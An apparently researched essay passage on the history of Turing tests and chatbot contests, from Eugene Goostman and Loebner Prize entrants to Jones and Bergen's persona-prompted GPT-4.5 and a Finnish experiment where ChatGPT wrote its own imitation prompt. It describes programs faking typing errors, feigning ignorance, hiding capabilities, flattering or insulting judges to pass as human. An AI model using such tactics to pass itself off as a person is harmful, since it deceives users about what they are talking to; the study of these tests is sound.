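The most famous persona of this kind was Eugene Goostman, a 13-year-old boy from Odesa, Ukraine. Vladimir Veselov and his colleagues started work on the program in 2001. It reached the 2005 Loebner final (Stern, 2005, *It's That Time of Year Again*) but never won the prize.

In an interview with RFE/RL (2014), Veselov said that his colleague Yevgeny Demchenko, who grew up in Ukraine, had come up with the character. The interviewer asked whether they had chosen a teenager because people would expect less skilful answers. Veselov agreed that this might have been part of the reasoning, but added that anyone can admit to not knowing something and that a program does not have to imitate a professor.

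*Can machines think?* (Warwick and Shah, 2015) describes a test at the Royal Society in London on 6 and 7 June 2014, in which Eugene and four other programs took part. Each of the thirty judges met every program once, in five sessions with a program in one window and a confederate in the other. Each session lasted five minutes, so a judge who divided the time equally had two and a half minutes for each partner. The confederates received no payment or other incentive and were told only to be themselves and not to reveal who they were.

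The judges knew that each pair contained one human and one machine. Even so, they gave a separate verdict on each partner, which could be "human", "machine" or "unsure". A program succeeded if the judge did not mark it as a machine. The results were:

- Eugene Goostman: 33% (ten judges)
- Elbot: 27% (eight)
- JFred: 20% (six)
- Ultra Hal: 13% (four)
- Cleverbot: 7% (two)

Warwick and Shah published the ten conversations in which Eugene succeeded. In these, six judges called it human and four were unsure, so only 20% of all thirty judges thought it was human. The table shows the verdicts on both conversation partners and what Eugene revealed about its character.

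| Chat | Verdict on Eugene | Verdict on confederate | What Eugene revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human, not a native speaker | Machine | Came from Odesa |
| 2 | Human | Human | A boy of 13 |
| 3 | Unsure | Unsure | Nothing |
| 4 | Human, a teenage girl, not a native speaker | Human | A Jewish boy |
| 5 | Unsure | Human | Came from Odesa |
| 6 | Unsure | Human | Nothing |
| 7 | Human, a man, native speaker | Human | Nothing |
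| 8 | Unsure | Machine | Called Eugene, male, had a guinea pig |
| 9 | Human, a man, not a native speaker | Human | Nothing |
| 10 | Human, a teenage boy, not a native speaker | Machine | Nothing definite |

The judge got both verdicts wrong in only two of the thirty pairs, chats 1 and 10. Four other judges called both partners human, although they knew that one was a machine. One judge who identified Eugene as a machine still gave it 100 out of 100 for humanlike conversation.

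In the first chat, the judge, an actress and writer, asked what Eugene had eaten for breakfast. The program replied, "I'm not going to answer such a provocative question!" It then asked about her work and offered to read her books "if they ain't too tedious". She corrected the grammar and called the remark rude, and Eugene told her to calm down. It mentioned Odesa only near the end, when she asked where it was from. In the other window, she asked the confederate about her worst memory, and the confederate described doing badly in her school exams. The judge seemed surprised that nothing worse had happened to her, and decided that the confederate was the machine.

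### How much did the character matter?

Warwick and Shah attributed Eugene's success to its having a character, often asking the judge stock questions, and making an occasional spelling mistake. They also thought the confederates had helped it by joking. In chat 8, for example, the judge asked a confederate how many left hands she had. She replied that she had as many left hands as right, and the judge marked her as a machine.

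Warwick and Shah pointed out that Eugene, which played a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, did not reveal its age or nationality in most of these chats. It gave its age once and mentioned Ukraine twice. Most of the judges therefore could not have forgiven its mistakes because of its supposed age and nationality, although that is the usual explanation for the result.

Judges could still have guessed some of the persona from the way Eugene wrote. Four of the six judges who called it human thought it was not a native speaker of English, and only one of those four had been told about Ukraine. The program's clumsy phrasing alone may have suggested a foreigner. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because judges answered the question about native language only after choosing "human". A judge who chose "human" for another reason would still have had to explain the clumsy English. Eugene's supposed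 age seems to have mattered less, since two judges took it for a teenager and two for an adult.

Eugene used its stock questions far more consistently. It asked where the judge lived or came from in all ten chats, and about the judge's job in seven. Warwick and Shah thought these questions let the program control the conversation, and that it often did worse when the judge took the lead. But they did not publish the twenty chats in which judges identified Eugene as a machine, so readers cannot tell whether it asked fewer questions or revealed more of its character in those chats.

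Elbot's score also makes it hard to attribute Eugene's result to its persona as a boy from Odesa. Elbot, Fred Roberts's program, presents itself as a robot, so being young or foreign cannot excuse its mistakes, yet it received only two fewer "human" verdicts than Eugene. It had fooled three of twelve judges in 2008, a similar proportion. A robot persona can still excuse mechanical replies, because a judge may assume that a program trying to pass as human would never admit to being a machine, and so take the admission for a person's joke.

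People do make such jokes. In chat 9, the judge told Eugene, "I'm a robot, don't destroy me, please". In chat 4, the judge asked a teenage confederate whether he was a cyborg, and he replied "maybe who knows", but the judge still marked him as human.

A joking excuse does not work on every judge. The science writer Bennie Mols, one of the thirty judges, described a conversation from the test in Communications of the ACM (2014). A program that Mols did not name said it could not send emails by itself because its makers feared someone might trick it into ordering magazine subscriptions. Mols already suspected it was a program and thought no human would talk about "my makers". The reply also came too quickly for a person to have typed something so long.

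### Did Eugene Goostman pass the Turing test?

Warwick and Shah claimed that Eugene was the first machine to pass Turing's test in unrestricted conversation. They relied on Turing's forecast that interrogators would be right no more than 70% of the time. Twenty of the thirty judges, or 67%, correctly identified Eugene as a machine. Warwick and Shah counted the four "unsure" verdicts as successes because an unsure judge has not made the right identification. That is a fair reading of Turing's wording, but his interrogator must say which partner is which and cannot answer "unsure". If only "human" verdicts count, Eugene falls short of the 30% error rate that the forecast implies.

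Critics also rejected the 30% mark itself. Murray Shanahan, a professor of computing, argued in Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test* that it was never Turing's pass mark, and pointed to the stricter comparison with a man in the machine's place. The Royal Society test did not include that comparison, but its results allow a rougher one. In the thirty pairs that included Eugene, most judges could tell the difference, calling the confederate human 23 times and Eugene human six times.

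Shanahan added that PARRY had already fooled about half of a group of psychiatrists in 1972, so Eugene would not have been the first to pass even by the organisers' criteria. This comparison is weaker because those psychiatrists read finished interviews and could not question PARRY themselves.

Shanahan also complained that the designers had bent the rules by inventing a 13-year-old Ukrainian, who could be expected to communicate poorly. Mols, too, wondered whether a program should be allowed to play a child. Warwick and Shah replied in effect that a program needs some character, because judges would detect it more easily without one. Language models have also done better in such tests when given a character to play. Turing set no minimum age for the person a machine should imitate, and a boy from Odesa is as human as an adult. But the persona makes the task easier, and a program that can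 pass for a child in a short chat may be far from able to pass for an educated adult.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that Eugene did not imitate a 13-year-old very well either. In *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman,” the Chatbot that's All Over the News* (Aaronson), he asked an online version of the program, possibly an older one, whether a shoebox was bigger than Mount Everest. It replied that it could not choose just then. Asked how many legs a camel has, it guessed "Something between 2 and 4. Maybe, three?" It gave the same answer for an ant. It said a millipede has two, though Chernobyl mutants might have up to five. The Chernobyl joke suits a Ukrainian boy, but Aaronson remarked that at 13 he had known how many legs a camel has.

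Some readers objected that Aaronson had ignored Eugene's questions and had not tried to have a normal conversation. He replied that he had been trying to unmask a robot as fast as possible. One reader proposed that a program should respond to baffling questions with confusion and then, as its simulated mood worsened, with abuse. PARRY had worked much the same way four decades earlier. Aaronson answered that many chatbots already did this and that anyone used to the tactic could easily tell they were talking to a program. Each judge at the Royal Society, however, met Eugene only once.

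Veselov told RFE/RL that the program was closer to entertainment than to artificial intelligence, and that "the robot as a literary and psychological creation" had passed the test. He acknowledged that many judges did not know how to ask tricky questions, but pointed out that Turing had wanted average interrogators.

A detailed persona also gives a judge more to check. Another of Aaronson's readers used a translation program to ask Eugene in Ukrainian where it lived, and Eugene did not understand the question. Eugene also still identified Leonid Kuchma, who had left office in 2005, as president of Ukraine. Veselov said the team had not updated it for the test because new material could interfere with the old. By June 2014 Russia had annexed Crimea and there was fighting in eastern Ukraine. When Eugene told the judge in chat 5 that it came from Odesa, the judge replied that the city was in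 the news a lot. Eugene said it had "dropped out of news with all this competition", and the judge marked it "unsure".

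## Typing errors, slang and hidden knowledge

Eugene Goostman's clumsy English made some judges think of a foreigner. Mistakes can also help a program without such a character, because people don't expect computers to make them. Turing's 1950 paper includes a sample exchange in which the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. After a pause of about thirty seconds, the reply is 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing explains later in the paper that a machine built for the game would make deliberate arithmetic mistakes, because perfect accuracy would expose it.

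*Chatbots' Greetings to Human-Computer Communication* (2016) pairs this example with a remark by Richard Wallace, who wrote A.L.I.C.E., that people tend to think a computer's replies should be fast, accurate, concise and truthful. A judge who thinks so will take a slow or mistaken reply as a sign of a person, and may take a quick, full and correct one as a sign of a machine, even when a person typed it.

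### The confederate who knew too much

Cynthia Clay, a writer and Shakespeare enthusiast, was one of the two confederates at the first Loebner contest in 1991. She had answered the newspaper advertisement, and the interviewers thought her knowledge of Shakespeare made her ideal for the role. *Turing Test, Etc* (Seibel, 1992) draws on the transcripts and an interview with Clay to describe how she played it. Nearly every judge asked for her favourite play, and she gave a different answer each time to keep herself interested. She warned judges that it was bad luck to name *Macbeth*. When one asked about Lady Macbeth's character, Clay pointed out the sinister "s" sounds in Lady Macbeth's speeches.

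Shieber counted three judges who classed Clay as a computer, but Robert Epstein, the contest's director, and Seibel both put the number at two. Seibel wrote that Clay was rated the most human of all, while Shieber, who refereed that day, wrote that the top rating went to Lisette Gozo, the confederate who talked about women's clothing. At least one judge reasoned that no human would know so much about Shakespeare. According to Christian, Clay took the mistake as a compliment.

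Christian thought her manner contributed as well as her knowledge, because she sometimes answered in the factual style of an encyclopedia. When a judge asked for her opinion of Shakespeare's plays, she called the question "pretty general" and asked for something more specific. That is a reasonable reply, but a program that hadn't understood the question could have given it too.

No program in the contest could have discussed Lady Macbeth as Clay did, but the judges may not have known this. Seibel reported that interviewers let applicants chat with ELIZA on a laptop with no wires attached, and more than half of the applicants said it was a human. People who knew so little about what programs could do at the time might also believe that a computer had absorbed all of Shakespeare.

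### Faked typing errors and delays

Joseph Weintraub's PC Therapist, the winner that year, made typing errors on purpose. It called whimsical conversation a "skrt of zig-zag" and typed "yku" for "you" when it asked how the judge would define it. Both errors replace an "o" with a "k", a nearby key, so they look like slips of the finger. People made similar errors that afternoon. Rose-Ann San Martino, one of the judges, typed "abouit math" and "whta changes" in questions to another program.

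Some contests also let judges see the rhythm of the typing. At the 1996 contest, letters appeared on the judge's screen as the hidden partner typed them. If a program simply printed its reply, a full sentence would appear instantly. To look like a human typist, it had to pause as if thinking, then release the letters at a plausible speed, with some wrong ones among them. Hutchens complained that he had to simulate all of this to have a chance of winning. He thought it violated Turing's idea that judges should have only the words to go on, although Turing's own example includes a pause.

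Other contests hid the rhythm of typing. In an early contest whose transcripts Education Week printed, the system held back each message and displayed it in a burst. A judge could still notice how long the reply took and whether it contained errors, but not hesitations in the middle of a word.

Michael Mauldin's Julia also simulated typing, with delays and uncorrected errors. Slow typing left the judge less time for questions, an advantage Philip Maymin's very slow program had in 1995. PC Therapist may have gained from this too. In the three exchanges that Shieber printed with their times, its replies came 61, 79 and 85 seconds after the judge's message. At that pace, the program could send only a few replies in a seven-minute conversation. It is unclear from the times whether Weintraub slowed the program on purpose or the equipment was slow.

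The contest's results cannot show how much the faked errors helped, because PC Therapist also had jokes and a convenient topic, and no judge talked to a version without the errors. The effect of slow replies is hard to isolate too, because a delay that makes a program look human also leaves judges less time to question it. To measure either effect, an organiser would have had to randomly assign judges to versions of one program that differed only in spelling or speed.

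### Spelling in ten million games

Language models make such tricks easier, because a developer can ask for spelling mistakes in plain English. *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) describes an online game by the Israeli company AI21 Labs that did this. In its first month, more than 1.5 million people played and made over ten million guesses. In each game, a player chatted for two minutes with a hidden partner, either another player or a language model, and then guessed which it was. Messages were limited to 100 characters, and players had 20 seconds to write each one, so each side usually sent four or five.

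The company wrote a variety of characters for its models. One was Maria, a production worker from Rio de Janeiro. Her instructions called for slang, short messages, some spelling mistakes and no capital letters. She was also supposed to be bad at maths and refuse factual questions. Other bots wrote without mistakes, so that players would not learn to recognise a single style. An artificial delay imitated human typing speed, and some bots left the chat if the player was offensive.

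Several of these instructions were meant to hide what the models could do. Players had realised that language models can write in many languages, so the developers told the bots to play people who knew only English. The developers also had to give the bots knowledge a person would have, such as the local weather and that day's news.

Players guessed correctly in 68% of all games, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. They recognised 60% of bots and 73% of human partners. They mistook the other 27% of human partners for machines, so the confederate effect was common, though some of these partners were imitating bots for fun.

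Many players treated misspellings and slang as signs of a human. Jannai and colleagues found that in about 26,000 conversations where someone commented on spelling, players recognised bots 54.7% of the time, about five percentage points below the usual rate. The researchers suspected that players had noticed an error, pointed it out and concluded that their partner was human.

The gap is unlikely to be due to chance with so many conversations, but it does not measure the effect of a typing error. The players who chose to comment on spelling may have been worse at spotting bots for other reasons. The bots that misspelt words may also have had more convincing characters. Many players must have noticed errors without mentioning them, and their games count towards the general figure. Players encountered the artificial delay together with everything else, so its contribution is unknown.

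### A shy young person who uses slang

Jones and Bergen's test, first released in 2025, gives much better evidence about what a character adds, because they ran the same models with and without one. Their main experiments consisted of 1,023 five-minute, side-by-side games. The judge had to pick which of two partners was human, so a program that judges could not tell from a person would be picked half the time.

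The judges and the human partners were either undergraduates at the University of California San Diego or people recruited online. The researchers told some of the models to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The table shows UC San Diego's figures for how often judges chose each program over the human it was paired with.

| Program | With the persona | Without it |
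|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 73% | 36% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B (Meta) | 56% | 38% |
| ELIZA | – | 23% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | – | 21% |

Judges chose GPT-4.5 with the persona significantly more often than they chose the real people. LLaMa's 56% was close enough to half that the difference could be due to chance. The students did slightly better than the online judges, perhaps because they could ask their partners about life on campus. Models still passed in a separate replication with fifteen-minute conversations. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, reported that three current systems reached at least 50% with suitable instructions.

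When the judges explained their choices, 27% of their reasons concerned linguistic style and 23% concerned how the partner interacted with them. Knowledge and reasoning mattered less than Turing might have expected. Jones and Bergen remarked that a model now has to feign ignorance to pass, since a partner who can answer everything is unlikely to be a person. Clay's knowledge had made her seem less human in 1991, when no program could have matched it. Bergen told the university that the models won by making the kinds of mistakes people make.

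The judges' reasons are weaker evidence than their choices. A judge who had a general impression that one partner was human still had to give a reason, and writing style is easy to point to. We also can't tell from the reasons whether slang, shyness or something else in the persona made the difference, because the researchers gave the models the whole persona at once.

ELIZA scored 23% without understanding anything. GPT-4o did no better, although it can answer far more questions. One likely reason is that GPT-4o wrote like an assistant. By 2025 many judges had used assistants such as ChatGPT and knew how they sounded, and ELIZA's short, unhelpful replies did not sound like that.

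### What the prompt added

Without the persona, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa did about equally well. The persona raised GPT-4.5's score by 37 percentage points but LLaMa's by only 18. So the instructions mattered a great deal, but their effect depended on how well the model could follow them. They would not have helped ELIZA, which would only have searched them for keywords.

The researchers had to decide what would seem human, which could take a lot of thought. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) includes an earlier prompt for GPT-4, which described a young and "kind of sassy" person who was not trying to convince anyone that they were human. The model could very occasionally use current slang such as "bet" and "fr" (short for "for real"), but never "mate", "innit" or other expressions labelled as dated in the prompt. It was told not to overdo slang, abbreviations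 or spelling errors, especially at the start of a conversation. The prompt also included important events that had happened since the model's training.

Weintraub and Hutchens made similar decisions about what judges would believe, but had to write code and stock replies to carry them out. A language model can take a short description of a person and apply it to questions that nobody prepared for. It can decide where a word like "fr" fits and keep the same tone throughout the conversation. In 2025, models still seemed to need people to provide the description. Bergen said they could appear humanlike but were perhaps less able to work out what that would take.

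### A model that wrote its own instructions

A Finnish experiment in May 2026 tested this last point. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, told ChatGPT 5.2 about their planned Turing test and asked it to suggest a prompt that would make a language model a credible imitator. They used the suggested prompt and added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer.

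The model's prompt described a Finnish student or working adult between 18 and 35 who was used to typing quickly on a phone. The character was to use incomplete sentences, show small hesitations and be occasionally inconsistent, and could forget details, answer evasively and use light humour or sarcasm. These instructions closely matched the tactics that Loebner entrants had used. The prompt also listed habits to avoid, including lists, textbook structure, overly balanced arguments and "continual friendly validation". These habits are typical of an assistant. Some may please a rater who wants a helpful answer, but here they would have revealed that the writer was a model.

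In the experiment, 36 people each judged one game, in Finnish. The judge's question went to another participant and to the model, and both answers appeared at the same time so that reply speed could not reveal which was the human's. The judge then said which answer came from the human, how certain they were and why. After at least three questions, the judge gave a final verdict.

Segersven and Henttonen had predicted that the judges would beat chance, because Finnish makes up a small part of the text that models learn from and spoken Finnish differs markedly from written Finnish. But 17 final verdicts were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. With so few judges, the result is also compatible with judges being right about twice as often as they are wrong, so it is weak evidence that Finns can't recognise the model at all.

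Judges gave reasons for their choices after each question, and in 23 cases a judge took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. Only 2 of these choices were correct, 15 were wrong and 6 were undecided. Segersven and Henttonen gave an example of how this clue misled people. One judge had asked what advice the partners would give their ten-year-old selves. The first answer was not to worry so much about other people's opinions, and the second was to take up exercise earlier and buy Bitcoin at 18. The judge chose the first as the human because it had a missing comma and a colloquial verb form.

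Across all 178 choices, judges who relied on language were wrong more often than right. Those who looked for memories, feelings and personal tastes did a little better than chance. The comparison between types of reasons is rough because the two researchers sorted the reasons by hand and at first disagreed on 69 of them. The count for colloquial Finnish is less uncertain because the judges named it themselves.

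In earlier studies of this kind, people tried to pass as members of a group they did not belong to, and language was the best way to catch them. An outsider can learn a group's facts more easily than its way of talking. The Finnish judges' method was therefore sensible against human impostors, but the model could imitate casual Finnish better than they realised.

The experiment weakens Bergen's suggestion that models need people to tell them how to seem human, at least for a newer model. But people still contributed. Segersven and Henttonen told the model what the test was for, and they acknowledged that matching the length of the human's answer may have helped it. ChatGPT 5.2 may also have learned how to seem human from the many published accounts of Turing tests, some of which include the prompts.

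Even when style misleads people, a conversation may contain other evidence of who wrote it. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) gave language models pairs of written dialogues and asked which one was between two humans. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was right about 78% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 76%, well above the 50% expected from guessing. These conversations were different from the Finnish ones, so the results do not show that the same models would have beaten the Finnish judges.

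Judges can't use typing as a clue when the conversation is spoken. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested systems that listen and talk. Human judges classified about 73% of the dialogues correctly, compared with 63% for the best of nine AI judges.

### Imitating someone the judge knows

The personas in these tests described a type of person, so judges had few facts to check. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, November 2026) proposed a harder version of the test, the Personal Imitation Game, in which the program has to pass as one particular person. The judge knows this person and chats for up to ten minutes in one room with two anonymous partners, the real person and an impersonator.

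The researchers first had ten groups of three people play the game among themselves. Each group discussed an invented emergency, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. The rules banned personal questions unrelated to the topic, because a question such as what the judge had given the person for a birthday would have revealed the answer immediately. The first Loebner contest had protected its programs with a similar limit on topics. The judges in the ten groups looked for familiar vocabulary and phrasing, personality traits such as curiosity, and facts about the person's life.

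The researchers then built a system to imitate one of themselves. It combined written instructions with real examples of that researcher's writing, found by searching ten years of personal messages. Its errors and slang now had to be ones that this researcher would plausibly type, rather than ones that merely seemed human in general.

Twenty of the author's friends and colleagues took part. In ten rounds, the author was absent, and the judge had to choose between the system and a friend who was imitating the author. Judges chose the system seven times. In twenty other rounds, the system competed against the author, and judges chose the author thirteen times. Neither result rules out chance. Judges guessing at random would produce a split at least as uneven as 7 to 3 about a third of the time, and one at least as uneven as 13 to 7 about a quarter of the time.

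## Flattery, mirroring and rudeness

Besides using typing errors and slang to look human, a program can try to win over the judge personally. The judges in Jones and Bergen's test did pay attention to how a partner treated them. The published transcripts contain little evidence that flattery won contests, even though it is the obvious method and people now worry about flattery from language models.

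### Compliments in the transcripts

The clearest example comes from the 1995 contest. In a conversation that Hutchens reprinted, PC Therapist greeted the judge with "i think you're cute" and asked whether they could get together later. The judge called it a sexist pig and objected to being judged on anything but brains. The program typed the word "sex" eight times and wrote that it had got that out of its system. The judge replied, "Daniel, I know it is you", and added that Daniel was supposed to be fooling the judge.

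If the judge meant this, the flirting had worked very well, because the judge believed a particular man was at the keyboard. The judge may have been joking, though, and the conversation soon stopped making sense. When the judge asked who Muddy Waters was, PC Therapist replied with a quip about people who drink only water. It didn't compliment the judge again in the extract, but it asked twice whether the judge had children.

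PC Therapist won that year, but the program it beat, Thomas Whalen's TIPS, had been openly hostile. Playing an office cleaner, TIPS said that people always blamed the cleaners when something went missing. When the judge asked, "you're a cleaner?", TIPS accused the judge of taking it for a thief, swore and demanded to be left alone. The judge complained about its manners, then asked where it worked and why its boss wanted to fire it. In these two conversations, the judges rebuked one program for flirting and the other for swearing, but kept talking to both.

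Joan, the 2006 winner, was friendly only some of the time. In the extracts that MIT Technology Review published, it said it was nice to meet the judge and asked who the judge's favourite author was. But when the judge praised one of its jokes, Joan replied "I know." It asked whether the judge had anything interesting to say, told the judge "You're a machine" and claimed to be much more intelligent than any man. It was more agreeable when one judge asked "Is it safe?" four times without saying what "it" was. Joan answered "Probably", asked for the judge's opinion, then said "Of course" and "Yes". None of these replies flattered the judges. John Barnden, one of the judges, said Joan was more coherent than the other programs, though very obviously a program.

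The best evidence for charm comes from the 2008 transcripts. Christian read them and found the confederates so dull that judges apologised to them. One judge felt sorry for the humans, who must be getting bored with talking about the weather, and another wrote "Sorry for being so banal." By contrast, one program had a judge typing "LOL" and smiley faces almost at once. Christian partly blamed the confederates, since the organisers usually advised them just to be themselves, while programmers had spent years studying which conversations went well.

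Christian describes how the judge reacted but not what the program had typed. It could have been complimenting the judge or telling jokes. A judge can also laugh at a program's jokes while knowing that it is a program.

Programs showed interest in judges more often than they praised them. People generally like the kinds of questions that Converse and Eugene Goostman asked, but those questions also kept the programs in control of the conversation. The transcripts don't show how much each of these effects mattered.

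The evidence that flattery won contests is much weaker than the evidence that evasion did. Programmers described how they built evasive replies and why they thought judges preferred them, and some of the code survives. Hutchens and Whalen both listed what they had learned about judges, and neither list mentions compliments. The evidence for flattery is mostly one flirtatious greeting and one amused judge. Nobody seems to have counted how often programs flattered judges, and published accounts quote only a small part of what the programs typed over 29 contests, so flattery may have been more common than those accounts suggest.

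### Praise that people knew was empty

Laboratory experiments provide better evidence that people like being flattered by a computer. Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, had 41 people work with a computer on a shared task and divided them into three groups according to the feedback they received:

- Sincere praise, which seemed to be based on how well the person had done
- Flattery, which was also praise, but which the person knew had nothing to do with their work
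- Generic feedback, with no praise

People in the flattery group reported a better mood than those who received generic feedback. They also thought they had performed better, rated the interaction more highly and had a better opinion of the computer. Their responses were similar to those of people who received apparently sincere praise.

Clifford Nass later retold the experiment in *The Man Who Lied to His Laptop*, a book he wrote with Corina Yen. According to the book, people considered the flattering computer as smart as the accurate one, even though the researchers had told them that it could not evaluate their work.

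Fogg and Nass's experiment had about fourteen people in each group, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference between sincere praise and flattery. It supports the claim that flattery works better than no praise more strongly than the claim that flattery works as well as sincere praise. Lee (2008) reported consistent findings from a trivia game whose players knew that the computer might give them wrong answers.

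In a 2004 experiment described in *The Media Equation and team formation* (Johnson and Gardner, 2007), only experienced computer users responded to flattery from a computer. They tended to believe what the computer told them, felt better for it and rated its performance more highly. Johnson and Gardner suggested that experienced users respond to praise out of habit, without considering where it comes from, but cautioned that there was still very little evidence for a link with experience.

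If that explanation is right, flattery should work less well on a contest judge, who is looking for signs of a machine and not responding automatically. Fogg and Nass's experiment also differs from a contest in a more basic way, because everyone in it knew they were working with a computer, and the researchers measured whether people liked it, not whether it seemed human. A judge could enjoy a program's compliment and still rank the program last for humanlikeness.

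### How MirrorBot copied other players

Imitation can please people much as praise does. Nass and Yen described a computer whose personality started out unlike the user's and then changed to match it. People liked this computer more, and thought it more intelligent, than one that was similar to them from the start. Nass and Yen explained this as people taking the change as unspoken praise.

Live Science's *People Respond to Computer's Flattery* reported an experiment led by Jeremy Bailenson of Stanford University, in which animated heads on a screen presented an argument. Some of the heads copied the listener's head movements after a four-second delay. Listeners found these heads more persuasive and did not notice the copying.

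The BotPrize, a contest for humanlike computer game bots, shows how well a program can do by copying. It began in 2008 and used *Unreal Tournament 2004*, a shooting game in which players try to kill one another in an arena. People controlled some of the characters, and programs called bots controlled the rest. Each player carried ordinary weapons and a "judging gun" for tagging opponents as human or bot.

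In 2012 two bots, MirrorBot and the University of Texas entry UT^2, shared the prize. According to UT Austin, both had a humanness rating of 52%, while the human players averaged 40%.

Mihai Polceanu, a Romanian computer scientist, wrote MirrorBot. In *The Believability Gene in Virtual Bots*, Polceanu, Mora and colleagues explain how it worked. Most of the time it behaved like an ordinary bot, finding its way around, collecting weapons and shooting at opponents. When it met a player who seemed peaceful, it began copying them. It classed players as aggressive if they shot directly at it with a weapon that could hurt it, even if they missed. It could copy anyone else, including players who fired a harmless weapon.

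MirrorBot then did the following:

1. It recorded the player's aim, movements, shots, jumps, crouches and choice of weapon, moment by moment.
2. It reversed the directions, as in a mirror. If the player stepped forward, MirrorBot stepped back, so the distance between them stayed the same.
3. It waited briefly before repeating each action, so that the total delay, including the lag on the network, was about as long as a person takes to react to what they see.

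MirrorBot copied the behaviour of the player in front of it, so it did not need a theory of how people behave. Polceanu and colleagues wrote that it could "borrow" the humanness of real people. ELIZA had similarly reused its users' words.

MirrorBot competed again in 2014, unchanged, under a harder scoring system. Players still judged one another during the game, but outside observers now judged them too, and the final score was the average of the two ratings. The table compares MirrorBot with the four human players.

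| Player | Judged during the game | Judged by watching | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 17% | 82% | 50% |
| MirrorBot | 20% | 73% | 47% |
| Second human | 19% | 63% | 41% |
| Third human | 18% | 65% | 41% |
| Fourth human | 12% | 62% | 37% |

MirrorBot won the contest and scored higher than three of the four people. Neither it nor any human reached the 50% that the rules required for a bot to count as human, and the best human scored 49.7%. Polceanu and colleagues argued that a fixed pass mark makes little sense if people can't reach it. One arena had low gravity, and players spent so much time gliding through the air that even the people looked like bots.

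It is hard to tell how much of this success came from copying, because MirrorBot also moved smoothly and aimed well, and nobody entered a version with the mirroring switched off. UT^2 earned the same rating in 2012 with a different method, which included using recordings of human players to get unstuck. The 2014 runner-up, NizorBot, did not copy its opponents either. Its makers evolved it over many generations of slightly different bots, with an expert picking the features that looked most human. It scored 41%, level with the second and third humans.

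### The rudest confederate

Charles Platt, a journalist and science-fiction writer, was the most successful participant in the 1994 Loebner Prize, though he wasn't charming. He was one of five human confederates that year. Robert Epstein told them that the judges' rankings would also decide which of them was the "most human human" and which was the least, and that the press might mention it. Platt recalled in *What's It Mean to Be Human, Anyway?* that he was afraid of coming last.

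Platt's topic was cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them. The first judge asked how cryonics differed from cryogenics. Platt couldn't think of a human-sounding answer to such a dry question, because strong feeling would have seemed false. But the question was annoying, and irritation is a human reaction, so he told the judge to stop asking boring questions. The judge replied sharply, and within minutes they were trading insults. When the next judge asked what cryonics was for, Platt answered that it would let him wake up in a future where people "no longer ask stupid questions".

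Platt was sure that another confederate, Linda Tontini, would win. She was a friendly, outgoing journalist whose topic was the Rolling Stones. When a judge asked her to complete the line "I can't get no...", she answered with the title of a different Stones song, "Sympathy for the devil". Platt worried that a judge who missed the joke would take it for a malfunction.

The judges ranked Platt the most human of all and Tontini the least human of the confederates. Three of the ten judges thought Tontini was a program. None of the judges mistook a program for a person that day. Platt attributed his success to being "moody, irritable, and obnoxious", while the other four confederates had been mild and polite.

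This was one person's explanation of a single afternoon's result, and other things may have helped Platt. He was vice president of a cryonics organisation and had plenty to say about the subject. His insults also fitted the questions. His remark about stupid questions correctly explained what cryonics is for, which a program with a stock of insults could not have done. Confederates can also win without being rude. Christian received the same title in 2009, and in Smithsonian Magazine's *Man or Computer?* he attributes this to filling his replies with personal details and paying as much attention to style as to content.

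Whalen's program, which won in 1994, was not rude or charming either. He had written it for the Canadian government to give shy people advice about sex, and had never meant it to seem human. It had only about 380 possible replies.

Platt's article influenced a later winner. Hutchens read it while preparing HeX for the 1996 contest and took it as a clue that a program should show human emotions. In the sample conversation he published, the user says he is feeling great, and HeX replies that this is his own business. When the user says this isn't very nice, HeX agrees and asks who cares. It later calls him a "yank" and explains that the word is a term of endearment. HeX's manner was one of its many tricks, so its victory doesn't show that rudeness helped. But Hutchens chose that manner because he thought rudeness had worked on judges, and he left no similar account of choosing to flatter them.

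### An hour and a half with MGonz

A program called MGonz had already shown how long insults could keep a conversation going. Humphrys wrote it in 1987 as a student in Dublin, as he explains in *How my program passed the Turing Test* (2008). It was a version of ELIZA that was abusive instead of sympathetic. If someone typed "ok", it replied that things were not ok at all, and if they typed "yes", it replied that it didn't believe them. When it had no better reply, it might write "ah type something interesting or shut up", or ask when the person had last had sex.

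MGonz could also be friendly. It sometimes told people they were obviously interesting, and it answered any sentence beginning "I love" with "ahh thats nice". Humphrys thought the mixture made it seem like someone with unpredictable and sometimes violent moods.

His fellow students knew it was a program, so in February 1989 he connected it to BITNET, a network linking universities, where it answered messages sent to him while he was away. On 2 May a stranger at Drake University in Iowa sent a message and stayed for an hour and a half, becoming more and more furious.

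The argument about sex started by accident. The stranger asked, "are there two people on your username?" The word "there" was on MGonz's list of sexual words by mistake, so the program asked when he had last had sex. He said it had been the day before. MGonz later asked again, this time for an honest answer, and he gave the same one. When the question came up once more, he admitted that it had been over 24 hours. MGonz had no memory and would have dropped the subject at once, but the stranger kept returning to it.

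The stranger noticed the repetition and told MGonz that it sounded like a robot, but he supposed that Humphrys had stored his favourite insults on special keys. When the program produced a new reply, he thought Humphrys had finally typed something himself. MGonz also had several lines saying it was a computer, but by chance it used none of them.

Humphrys credits MGonz's aggression, its prying questions and its habit of calling people liars, but also surprise. Unlike a Loebner judge, the stranger had no reason to expect a program. He was also unusual in continuing to talk. Other people who came across MGonz without warning gave up almost immediately, and Humphrys had been waiting for someone who wouldn't. One long quarrel shows that insults can hold a person's attention, but not that they would often fool a judge.

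### Talking about the person

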